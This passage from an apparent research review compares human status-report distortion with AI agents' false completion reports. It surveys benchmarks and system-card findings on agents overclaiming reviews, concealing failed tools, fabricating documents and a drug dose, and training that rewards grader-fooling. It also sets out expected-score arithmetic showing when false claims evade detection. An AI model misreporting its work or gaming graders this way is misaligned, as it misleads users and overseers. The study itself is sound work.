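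Tourish draws partly on his own experience of assessing communication in companies. He is trying to persuade managers to change, so he has reason to choose vivid cases. One is the British retailer Marks & Spencer, whose profits collapsed in the late 1990s. People who reported directly to the chairman later admitted that they had avoided giving him bad news because they feared his anger. Such cases show that distortion can reach the top of a large company, but investigators look at companies that fail, not at those with the same habits and better luck.

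### Software status reports

A project status report is the closest human parallel to an agent's completion report. Its author, who usually did the work or managed the people who did, tells a superior how much is finished. The parallel is especially close in software projects, because an executive can rarely judge unfinished code by looking at it.

Barndt gave three reasons to expect filtering in projects of any kind, and only the last is a motive to make things look better. Team members often don't know what the manager needs to hear, partly because they see only their own piece of the project. Much of the reporting happens in unplanned conversations, where people forget things or cut the message short when the manager seems impatient. And members of temporary teams may not know their supervisor well enough to trust him with unpleasant news.

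Jeff Smith and Mark Keil (2003), in *The Reluctance to Report Bad News on Troubled Software Projects*, borrowed a model from research on whistle-blowing. People who notice that a project is in trouble must first decide that it ought to be reported, then accept that reporting it is their own responsibility, before they decide whether to speak. An employee who keeps quiet may be afraid, but may also think that the problem is minor or that telling management is someone else's job. Reassuring employees that they won't suffer for speaking up would help only with the fear.

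Snow, Keil and Wallace surveyed project managers for *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (2007), asking how often they biased their reports and in which direction. The results indicate that managers biased reports about 60% of the time and were twice as likely to make a project look better as to make it look worse. That would make roughly 40% of all reports too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic.

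Inaccurate reports are upward distortion only when they are too optimistic. Managers may also exaggerate difficulties to get a later deadline or a larger budget, so a study that counted every inaccurate report would overstate how often managers hide bad news.

Snow and colleagues also distinguished bias from honest error, since a manager may misjudge how a project is going and then also shade the report. Using a mathematical model of the reporting process, they estimated that only 10–15% of biased reports described the project correctly. In these cases, the manager was too optimistic about the project but shaded the report towards pessimism, so the two errors cancelled out. An executive can't recover the truth just by assuming every report is too optimistic, because some managers have already shaded theirs towards pessimism.

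In *Selective Status Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, Charalambos Iacovou, Ronald Thompson and Smith (2009) found that selective reporting by project managers was related to the power of the executive they reported to, their trust in that executive, and how well the executive communicated with them. Read had studied two of these factors in manufacturing-era hierarchies nearly half a century earlier, which suggests that he asked good questions even if his measure was imperfect.

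Iacovou and colleagues also found that projects with more optimistic reporting performed worse. Optimistic reports could cause this by keeping executives from stepping in while a problem is still manageable. But managers of failing projects have more bad news to hide, so poor performance may lead to optimistic reports. Both could happen in the same project, since a manager who hides a small delay in March may have a much larger one to hide in June.

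### What surveys of distortion can measure

Many of these findings depend on what subordinates say about their own honesty. People who hide problems from a boss may also hide the habit from a researcher, so surveys probably underestimate how often it happens. Surveys can also mislead about the causes of distortion. If ambitious employees are more protective of their reputations, they may be less willing to admit to distortion, and a survey will make them look more honest than they are. Employees who trust their boss may not think of a tactfully softened report as distortion, which would make trust look more effective at reducing distortion than it is.

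Role-play experiments avoid this problem. O'Reilly and Roberts, and Boyles and Wicker, gave participants the information to report, so the researchers knew exactly what each subordinate could have reported. But role-play removes the career, salary and long acquaintance with the boss that are most likely to make a real report differ from a message to a stranger.

Much of the research on ambition, trust and influence is also more than 40 years old. Many managers can now check a shared task list or test results without asking anyone, and subordinates have less reason to conceal what the boss can already see. But a task marked "done" in a shared list is itself a report by the person who did the work, and a better tool for passing it along doesn't make it more accurate.

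The software studies improve on the older surveys because they cover a particular kind of report and separate optimistic from pessimistic bias. But they still rely on project managers' accounts of how the reports compared with the facts. A stronger test would compare status reports with an independent record of the work. Few workplaces keep a record detailed enough to show what an employee knew when writing the report, though an AI agent's transcript provides much of that information.

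## How often worker agents' completion reports are false

Researchers who compare agents' reports with records of the work have found rates of false reporting from 3% to more than 90%. Some counted every report, some only reports on unfinished work, and some only the claims that users complained about. An average of these rates would therefore be meaningless, and each rate makes sense only in the context of the task that produced it.

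### Long tasks that agents could have finished

Smyth and colleagues wanted to know how agents report on work that is tedious but possible. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, consists of five reviews, each of which ends in a one-page brief for the user:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a security review of the configuration of a cloud system (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
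- a check of a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next few weeks, drawn from its backlog (519 files)

The agents had working tools and all the files they needed. The largest collection of files took up 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models tested, so when agents running on those models skipped files, it wasn't simply because they had run out of room.

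Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models. Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line software, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each review 20 times, except for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three reviews of code. This left 1,140 runs.

In 774 of the runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. That isn't dishonest in itself, since a sensible reviewer may search for likely trouble spots and skip the rest. But the agent disclosed the gap in only 152 of the 774 reports, omitted it in 213, and claimed a complete review in 409. These omissions and false claims made 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews misleading, or 54.6% of all reports.

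The table shows how each model reported on the reviews it left incomplete, out of 100 runs (40 for Gemini 3.1 Pro).

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admissions | Omissions | Overclaims | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
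| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

The models' ranking depends heavily on whether omissions count. Grok-4.6 explicitly made a false claim about only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews, by far the lowest rate of overclaiming, but it didn't mention the gap in another 54. Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or claimed to have read everything, so it has the lowest misleading rate when omissions are included but the fifth-highest rate of explicit overclaims. A user who wants to know which files haven't been read is better off with Opus 5, even though it makes more false statements.

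Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, so the false claims can't be explained just by agents losing track of a few files. In a further experiment with six of the models, more capable models in a family were no more honest about incomplete reviews, and requiring agents to delegate to subagents improved coverage, but most incomplete reviews were still misleading.

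The researchers had planted one to four defects in each collection and checked each report for every one of them. Agents that overclaimed missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file, 42.0% for agents that omitted the gap, and 76.8% for agents that admitted it.

That last figure is a reason for caution about the comparison. Agents made more of their admissions in the proof review, where the planted errors were especially hard to find, so the pooled rates mix easy and difficult tasks. Agents missed defects largely because they hadn't read the relevant lines, not because they overclaimed. They reported only 1.8% of the defects for which they had not seen all the evidence. But an overclaim removes the user's reason to look for missed defects, while a user who reads an admission knows that some may remain.

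The benchmark also misses some false claims about files that agents did open. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs it approved the proof, restated the faulty step in its correct form, and wrote that every step had a justification. The faulty step was the only one without a justification. The main experiment wouldn't count this statement as an overclaim, because the model had opened the file.

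The rates of 67.9% and 80.4% come from demanding reviews, and the difficulty was partly deliberate. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mostly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made them unusually hard for Anthropic's models. They warn against applying the rates to agents' work in general, and five tasks are too few to show how the rate varies with the kind of work.

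### Reports on failed tasks

Guo and colleagues built a benchmark of 200 impossible tasks in eight settings, including medicine, law and economics. The agents could still list the files in a folder and search the web.

| Task | What goes wrong | Average rate of concealment | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question from a file | Every tool for reading the file fails | 62.5% | GPT-4.1, 27.5%; Kimi-k2, 97.5% |
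| Answer a question from a file | The file opens but lacks the information | 76.4% | Llama-3.1-405B, 55.0%; Kimi-k2, 90.0% |
| Answer a question from a file | The file is unreadable, but a readable file with a similar name seems to hold the answer | 53.6% | Llama-3.1-405B, 2.5%; GLM-4.5, 90.0% |
| Download a document, then do a second task | The agent has no download tool | 72.0% | Gemini-2.5-Pro, 30.0%; two models, 97.5% |
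| Download a document, then do a second task | The document does not exist | 60.7% | GPT-5, 0.0%; DeepSeek-V3.1-terminus, 82.5% |

The rate of concealment combines two of the benchmark's measures. For four of the tasks, it is the "non-failure rate", the share of cases in which the agent did not report the problem. For the task with the similar file, it is the "decoy fallback rate", the share of cases in which the agent answered from the wrong file without telling the user.

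One agent had to find a dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner. According to its log, it found none, but it then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Other agents wrote whole documents, such as medical records, saved them under the names the user had asked for and analysed them as if they had downloaded them. The "file fabrication rate" measures how often agents did this without any hint that the document was synthetic. It averaged 22.3% when the download tool was missing and 45.0% when the document didn't exist.

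A fourth measure, the "hallucinated-answer rate", has even worse averages, 97.2% and 90.3% in the two download tasks. These are much less surprising if the measure shows how often agents made up an answer once they had hidden the failed download, as seems to be the case. Guo and colleagues instead describe it as the share of cases in which the agent did both, counting only cases where the second task depended on the document. That description seems inconsistent with the results for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which scored 100% on this measure when it had no download tool but concealed the problem in only 30% of those tasks. The percentages also imply that the number of cases counted differs between models.

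Newer models have replaced all eleven that Guo and colleagues tested, so the table describes agents in 2025 and shouldn't be used to judge current ones. Progress was already uneven in GPT-5. It disclosed the problem every time a document didn't exist, which Guo and colleagues credit to measures against deception that OpenAI describes in the model's system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's capabilities and risks). But it still concealed the problem in 72.5% of the tasks without a download tool and 62.5% of the tasks with broken reading tools.

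The required answer format also affected how often agents concealed failures. Many of the file questions required a fixed format, such as one option from a list. An agent that can reply only with an option has no permitted way to say that the file wouldn't open, so some of the concealment may come from following instructions. Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement for three of the more deceptive models. Concealment fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-terminus, from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5, and from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi-k2. These are large drops, but the agents still hid about half or more of the failures when they were free to mention them.

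The researchers also removed the second task from the download requests, reasoning that a second task gives the agent something positive to report. Concealment fell by 20 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.1-terminus, 14 for Kimi-k2 and 2.5 for GLM-4.5. The agents fabricated files about as often as before, or slightly more often. Removing hints about what the document contained made little difference to concealment or fabrication. Explicit instructions not to guess reduced concealment but did not eliminate it.

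Agents also fail at tasks that they could have completed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied what he calls false success, in which an agent says it has completed a task but the state of the environment shows otherwise. He used 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. He sorted the failed runs into false successes, honest failures and ambiguous cases, and his classification agreed with human annotators 91.5% of the time.

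False successes made up 45–48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but 3% of those in the telecoms tasks. The telecoms tasks are "dual-control", meaning the customer can also act on the system. Perhaps agents make fewer false claims when a customer can see whether the phone works, or perhaps the conversation continues until the problem becomes obvious. Either explanation would fit Herbert Simon's suggestion that subordinates report bad news if the boss would find out anyway. Advani's comparison can't isolate the cause, though, because the telecoms tasks also differ in other ways.

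Advani also studied 1,879 runs of AppWorld, in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. Among runs in which a coding agent assessed its own work and explicitly stated whether it had succeeded, the agent falsely claimed success in 75.8%. This figure excludes runs in which the agent failed and made no clear claim either way.

### Reports to programmers at work

Yang and colleagues studied reports from real programming work, where programmers set both easy and difficult tasks and nobody sabotages the tools. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and coding agents on public software projects. They took one report from each session where possible and kept the 435 that described work on a task. One researcher compared each report with what the agent had done beforehand, and another checked the result.

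Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. When they later tested ways of detecting unfaithful claims, they used 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports, or nearly six per report. An unfaithful report may therefore be mostly accurate, but a programmer has no way of knowing which part is wrong.

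The 37.24% figure could be too high or too low for coding agents in general. When Yang and colleagues lacked the evidence to settle a claim, they left it unresolved but kept the report in the total, which lowers the rate. Their sample comes from programmers who chose to have their sessions recorded, and sessions that ended in abandoned work may have left no record. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of these reports, not an estimate for the whole collection.

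Some of the unfaithful claims also don't flatter the agent. Yang and colleagues developed their categories from the separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged:

- Overstated success covers 235 claims (69.3%).
- Misreported observations cover 45 claims (13.3%), such as wrong counts and misread test results.
- Faulty technical explanations cover 42 claims (12.4%), such as naming a cause that the agent had not established.
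- Misattributed evidence covers 28 claims (8.3%), in which the agent credited real work or results to the wrong file, version or source.

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims fall into more than one category. In one case of misreporting, an agent added four items to a list of six and reported that the list had grown to 14. The error doesn't make the work look better, so it isn't upward distortion, though it would still count towards a total of unfaithful claims.

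In most of the 235 overstatements, the agent had done real work. In 110 of them, it claimed to have finished everything when it had left out a required part. One agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests successfully and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the user's request was still open. In another 71 overstatements, the agent promised that the software would work under a condition it did not handle.

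In the remaining 56 cases, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked. (Two claims appear in more than one of these groups.) One agent tested a plugin against a simulated version of its host program and assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but it froze when the user tried it. A human programmer might well make the same mistake, which suggests that some overstated success is overconfidence about work the agent really did. Such overconfidence is quite different from claiming to have read 239 files that the agent never opened, although a user who relies on either report may end up with software that doesn't work.

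In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined far more sessions (20,574, from 1,639 software projects), but only for problems that programmers noticed. They looked for episodes in which the programmer objected to something the agent had done, and sorted the objections into seven kinds. One kind, inaccurate self-reporting, accounts for 22.58% of the episodes, according to Smyth and colleagues.

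That percentage is a share of complaints, so it does not measure how often reports are false. Yang and colleagues started their search for cases from 1,221 annotations in Tang and colleagues' category. If those are all the annotations in that category, programmers objected to a report about once every 17 sessions. Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in more than a third of the reports they checked, so programmers probably did not object to most such claims. Some of those claims may have been too minor to mention, and programmers may have believed others.

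Tang and colleagues also found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of problems while the overall rate of problems fell. The share could have grown without an increase in false reports if agents improved faster at other things, such as understanding what the programmer wanted. But the finding suggests that false reporting has been slower to improve than many other faults.

### Whether the errors favour the agent

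*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether agents' reporting errors tend to be overstatements. Sabotaged tasks can't show this, but *AgentSWE* used tasks in which an agent could have reported too little. It tested coding agents based on five models on 25 tasks of three types: creating a new agent from a written description, adding features to an existing agent, and improving an agent's score on a test.

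For the first and third types, they compared the coding agent's final report with its recorded actions, the files it delivered, and the feedback it had received along the way. They counted a report as unsupported only if this record contradicted it. The agents wrote 61 final reports in these two types of task:

| Kind of report | Creating an agent | Improving an agent | Contradicted by the record |
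|---|---|---|---|
| Claims completion | 23 | 17 | 9 |
| Admits partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 | 0 |

All nine unsupported reports claimed completion. If those nine had fallen at random among the 61 reports, the chance of this would be only about 1.6%, assuming the reports were independent. That assumption is doubtful because the reports come from only five models, so the true chance is somewhat higher.

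A more serious problem is that the coding agents rarely did well. The agents they built averaged 11.2 out of 100 on cases the coding agents had not seen, so a report that admitted failure was very likely to be right. A coding agent could still have understated its work by forgetting a test it had run or a feature it had built, but an equally strict audit of tasks that agents usually complete would be a much better test of whether they ever do this.

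One of the nine reports contains an error that makes the results look worse than they were. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round of development, although one of them had scored 36 and then 22. But the same report left out four cases in which the model's changes had made the results worse, and it gave too favourable a picture overall.

The other examples are more straightforward. Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete and validated, with all its citations working. One round earlier, both of the agent's trial cases had scored 5 out of 100, with feedback that none of the citations matched. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had checked the final version of a program that repairs software, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. It may well have believed that its last changes were harmless.

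In the second type of task, Wang and colleagues checked what the modified agents reported when they ran, not what the coding agents that built them reported. The coding agents delivered something in 33 runs, and in 13 of these the modified agent made at least one claim that its own records contradicted. One agent described a change to a user's files as "applied exactly once" when it had not applied the change. Each modified agent ran on six cases and was counted if it made a false claim in any of them, so 13 out of 33 is not a rate per report.

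### What developers have found in their own models

Smyth and colleagues cite system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI to show that developers now audit their models for false reports of completion, but they quote no rates from the cards. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the cards for its Claude 5 models and acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. In its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

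These acknowledgements are good evidence that the problem exists, since a developer has little to gain by inventing it. OpenAI's acknowledgement also concerns coding traffic, where no outside researcher has designed the tasks to be difficult. But "overclaiming success" could mean anything from fabricating a test result to being too confident in a repair, so the cards can't confirm the rates in OverclaimBench.

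In OverclaimBench, the three GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, and the three Claude models did so in 73.0%. Each company's models ran in that company's own software, with its own instructions and tools, so the figures compare the products as people use them. Some of the difference may come from the software rather than the models.

### Why the rates are so far apart

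The choice of total alone can change a rate considerably. Smyth and colleagues' 80.4% falls to 54.6% if the total includes complete reviews, and to 35.9% if only explicit overclaims count. The last figure is close to the 37.24% that Yang and colleagues found in everyday programming, but the similarity means little because the former comes from long reviews in which agents claimed to have read every file, while the latter includes errors as small as a wrong count.

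Task difficulty affects the rate of false reports because an agent that finishes its task can truthfully report success. Guo and colleagues' agents could not finish theirs, and most of Smyth and colleagues' agents did not finish because they skipped files. The rate can also vary by setting under the same definition. Advani found about fifteen times as many false successes per failure among airline and retail customers as among telecoms customers. A rate measured on one kind of work is therefore a poor predictor of the rate on another, even for the same model.

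Researchers also disagree about what makes a claim false. Yang and colleagues count any claim that goes beyond the evidence, while Wang and colleagues count only claims that the evidence contradicts. Wang and colleagues describe eleven agents, built by coding agents, that scored at least 90 on the trial cases but averaged 9.9 on new ones. If a coding agent had reported that one of these worked well on the trial cases, they would not have counted the report as false, however badly the agent it built did on new ones. This narrower definition helps explain why they found only 9 unsupported reports in 61, or about 15%, even though most of the work failed.

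The remaining difference is who decides whether a report is false. Programmers objected to few of the reports they received, while researchers with the full record objected to far more. Language models are not necessarily better judges than programmers. Advani tested how well five of them could detect false claims of success, using five different prompts and full descriptions of the tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 on the customer-service runs or 0.54 on AppWorld. The models responded to confident closing language in the customer-service runs and to the amount of activity in AppWorld, when they should have checked whether anything had changed. Simple programs that weigh how often particular terms occur scored 0.83 and 0.95, respectively.

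The judges in the two main benchmarks have narrow tasks. Smyth and colleagues use a program to work out which files the agent opened, so the judge only has to compare the report with that list. Guo and colleagues set the task up to fail, so their judge mainly has to check whether the report mentions the problem. This makes both sets of results more trustworthy than those from simply asking a model to spot false reports, but the approach works only where researchers know in advance what the agent needs to do and can tell whether it did it.

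## How training can reward the appearance of success

Advani tested language models as judges and found that confident closing language swayed them. Such a judge lets false reports through, and if a developer uses it as a grader in training, agents may also learn to write them.

### How training strengthens a false claim

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat what it did in its high-scoring attempts. Suppose an agent must review 40 payments files and the grader reads only its final report. In some attempts the agent opens 25 files and says so. In others it opens 25 files but writes that it read all 40. If the grader scores the false report higher, training makes the agent more likely to write that false claim next time. This can happen even if the agent doesn't want to deceive anyone or know that a grader exists.

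Developers often give one score to a whole attempt, as Smyth and colleagues point out, so training strengthens steps that nobody checked along with the steps that earned the score. An agent that finds both security faults and then makes a false claim about the other 15 files gets a single good score for all of it. Scoring each step separately is one remedy, but it differs from showing the grader the transcript, since a grader can read every tool call and still return one number. For overclaiming, showing the grader the transcript matters more than scoring each step, because a final message can't establish that the work took place.

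Some evidence suggests that assurances can mislead graders. Smyth and colleagues cite research in which human evaluators rated assertive answers as more factual even when they were not, and in which training on human feedback made models more convincing without making them correspondingly more correct. Yang and colleagues give two examples from automated training. In Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that predicts what an agent's tools will return began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge but not its accuracy. In SALMON, an assistant began ending its answers by calling them helpful or perfect, and its developers had to add a principle against judging its own performance.

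Graders aren't fooled by everything, though. Yang and colleagues also cite tests in which a fixed persuasive response with no content about the task won less than 1% of comparisons with a GPT-4 model's answers. More carefully structured attacks did better. An assurance probably works best when it accompanies some real work, as it usually would for an agent that has read 25 of 40 files.

### A model of the grader's limited view

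Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this problem mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a person compares pairs of attempts and training favours the kind that the person prefers. Each attempt has a true value *G*. The standard theory assumes that the person sees everything and prefers attempt *A* to attempt *B* with probability

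1 / (1 + e^(−β(*G*(*A*) − *G*(*B*))))

where β measures how consistently the person picks the better one. If the two attempts are equally good, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as *A* gets better. With enough comparisons, training can work out the true value of every attempt, up to a constant that makes no difference to which behaviour is best.

In Lang and colleagues' version, the person sees only observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what probably happened. The person then compares the attempts by their expected value under that belief. The training algorithm still processes these comparisons as if the person had seen everything, so it learns to score attempts by how good they look rather than how good they are.

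A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions. Let *J* be the average true value of a policy's attempts and J_obs their average apparent value. The person may overestimate some attempts and underestimate others, so let E⁺ be the policy's average overestimate and E⁻ its average underestimate. Then

J_obs = *J* + E⁺ − E⁻

Training raises J_obs. It can do this by improving the work, by increasing overestimates, or by reducing underestimates. Lang and colleagues define two ways in which this goes wrong, each relative to some reference policy:

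- **Deceptive inflation:** E⁺ is higher and J_obs is higher. The person overestimates the agent more, and the agent looks better.
- **Overjustification:** E⁻ is lower and *J* is lower. The person underestimates the agent less, but the agent does worse overall.

Overjustification is the less obvious of the two, since informing people is usually good. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to discuss what to do next. Explaining it for the full hour would tell the adviser more but waste the meeting. An agent might similarly run needless tests because they look diligent in a report.

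Their main theorem applies when the same events always produce the same observations. It compares a policy that looks best but isn't with one that is best but doesn't look it. The first policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to the second.

This follows from the equation. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower *J*, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger, which requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both. A higher E⁺ with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ with the lower *J* is overjustification.

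### Hidden errors and silent logs

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs software while a person sees only the log. In one example, the agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. If nothing about a package appears in the log, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. If the person isn't suspicious enough, training favours hiding the error.

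Another example more closely resembles an omission in a completion report. A successful installation leaves no message, so an empty log could mean that the agent succeeded or that it skipped the installation. Lang and colleagues simulated this with an artificial evaluator. When the evaluator assigned a 90% probability to success after seeing an empty log, the agent learned to skip the installation. At 10%, it learned to install the package with unwanted, detailed logging. The best policy in both cases was to install it with ordinary logging. A user who assumes that a report would have mentioned any gaps is like the evaluator that assigned 90%.

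These simulations use only three actions, so they confirm the mathematics but can't show how large the effect is in a real model. The theorem also concerns the policies that training would reach with unlimited comparisons. Real training stops well before that, and a developer may correct the problem during training.

Lang and colleagues also don't model the case in which the agent itself tells the person what happened, as it does in every completion report. They mention it as a further problem, giving the example of an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures them that the value is rising. One could add reports to their model by treating each message as part of the environment, like another log file, and the theorem would then seem to apply. If anything, reports make the problem worse, because an agent can write a false sentence more easily than it can hide an error.

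Accounting for what the evaluator can see helps to some extent. When Lang and colleagues built the evaluator's limited view into the training, the agent found the best policy in three of four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, it kept hiding errors because the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to determine what the evaluator valued. The method also requires the developer to know what the evaluator would believe after each possible observation, which is hard for a log file and much harder for a report on 240 proofs.

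### When a false claim pays

A small calculation shows how much depends on the chance of detection. The scores here are invented for illustration. Suppose an agent has failed to finish a task and must now write its report. An admission scores *h*, which is less than the 1 that the grader gives for success. A false claim of completion also scores 1 if the grader doesn't detect it, but −*c* if it does. If the grader detects false claims with probability *d*, a false claim scores (1 − *d*) − *dc* on average. It pays when

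(1 − *d*) − *dc* > *h*

or equivalently when *d* is less than (1 − *h*) / (1 + *c*).

With *h* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.5, a false claim has a higher expected score than an honest report whenever the grader catches fewer than about 53% of false claims. The table applies these scores to three tasks.

| Unfinished task | Chance of detection | Average score for a false claim | Score for an admission |
|---|---|---|---|
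| Repair a program that has automated tests | 90% | −0.35 | 0.20 |
| Summarize a long document that the grader knows slightly | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Read 240 proofs in full | 10% | 0.85 | 0.20 |

Raising the penalty helps little on the proofs. With a 10% chance of detection, *c* would have to reach 7, seven times the reward for success, before an admission scored as well on average as a false claim. Pass-or-fail grading gives every failure 0, whether or not the agent admits it, so *h* and *c* are both 0 and a false claim scores better on average than an admission unless the grader catches every one.

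Graders probably penalize omissions less than false claims, since an agent that never explicitly claimed to have read everything has said nothing that the grader can mark as false. If an undetected omission scores 1, a detected one scores 0, and an admission scores 0.2, leaving out the gap yields a higher expected score than admitting it whenever the chance of detection is below 80%.

Tasks that are hard to check are often also hard to finish, which strengthens the incentive to make false claims. An agent that completes a task 95% of the time must choose between admitting failure and falsely claiming success in only 5% of attempts. If the task is also easy to check, as in the first row, always making the false claim instead of admitting failure loses the agent about 0.03 points per attempt. An agent that completes a task 30% of the time faces this choice in 70% of attempts, and if detection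 is as unlikely as in the last row, always making the false claim gains it about 0.46 points per attempt. Training would therefore push hardest towards false claims on the long, tedious jobs that people least want to check and most want to delegate.

This agrees with Smyth and colleagues' argument that completing a task takes more effort as it becomes harder or more tedious, while claiming to have completed it remains easy. They cite METR, an organization that tests advanced AI models, which found that cheating was concentrated on its hardest tasks. They also cite experiments in which training on short tasks led agents to stop early even when they could have continued. Stopping early would leave more gaps to report.

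The calculation treats each task separately, but an agent trains on many. Suppose the grader has a 90% chance of detecting a false claim of success on half of the agent's unfinished tasks and a 10% chance on the other half. An agent that always admits failure averages 0.2, and one that always claims success averages 0.25. An agent that claims success only on the tasks where detection is unlikely, and admits failure on the rest, averages about 0.53. These scores favour a model that learns to predict which false claims its grader will miss.

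### The case of o3

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known example of a model that invented actions. In April 2025, researchers at Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which Smyth and colleagues cite as confirmation that models claim actions they never took. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, reported finishing tasks it hadn't finished, and made up past experiences.

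o3 was deceptive most often when it lacked something it needed. OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about charts and classified 87% of o3's responses as deceptive. The figure was 61% when o3's browsing tools were broken and 47% on coding tasks with an obstacle it couldn't overcome. In a sample representing ordinary conversations, a program that reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) flagged only about 4.8% of responses. That figure covers deception of every kind, some of it minor, but the contrast is what one would expect if o3 mostly makes false claims in place of work it couldn't do.

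In the system card, OpenAI suggests that models "may learn" during reinforcement learning to be overconfident, to cheat or to trick fallible graders, because they earn a high reward when this succeeds. It presents o3 as an example, and mentions that models can also pick up deception from the text they are trained on before reinforcement learning. Smyth and colleagues put it more firmly, writing that OpenAI attributes o3's false claims to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

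OpenAI can inspect o3's training records, so its explanation is more credible than an outsider's guess, but the company does not report testing it. OpenAI reduced false claims in o3's successor by rewarding the model for admitting that it could not complete impossible tasks. This shows that rewards can change how a model reports its work, but it does not show that rewards caused the original problem.

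GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, may be a clearer example. A forum user, Jayjader, quotes a passage that appears to come from OpenAI about a training bug that accidentally rewarded superficial use of web tools. According to the passage, the model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, and this made up most of its deceptive behaviour after release. OpenAI confirms the behaviour in its documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which lists "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" among the deceptive behaviours present in GPT-5.1 Thinking. If the quoted explanation of the cause is accurate, it connects a specific grading mistake to the false impression it rewarded, which the explanation of o3 doesn't.

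### Models that follow the grader

Rewarding false claims could leave a model with a narrow habit, such as ending every report with "all files reviewed". It could also create a more general tendency to work out what the grader wants and do it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this tendency reward-seeking. The paper defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards, so a model that scores well without any notion of a grader isn't a reward-seeker.

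Some models reason openly about how they will be graded. In a test about falsifying a survey, OpenAI recorded a model writing that "we only care about grade for this conversation". But a model can act on beliefs about its grader without mentioning them. Its behaviour in training doesn't reveal those beliefs either, because a model that seeks reward and a model that sincerely wants to help act the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

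Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that described the grader's preference as a fact. A capable model might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt, or recognize a test. The researchers made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader wanted one thing and the developer wanted the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. A model is siding with the grader if each copy does what it learned the grader wants.

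The conflict is essential to the method because a model that learns only that graders like a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please users.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which they had trained to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method mostly identified whom each version was trained to please, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. They attribute this partly to weak training and partly to the original model, which already favoured the grader. That is plausible, but it means the method is better at comparing models than at measuring any one of them exactly.

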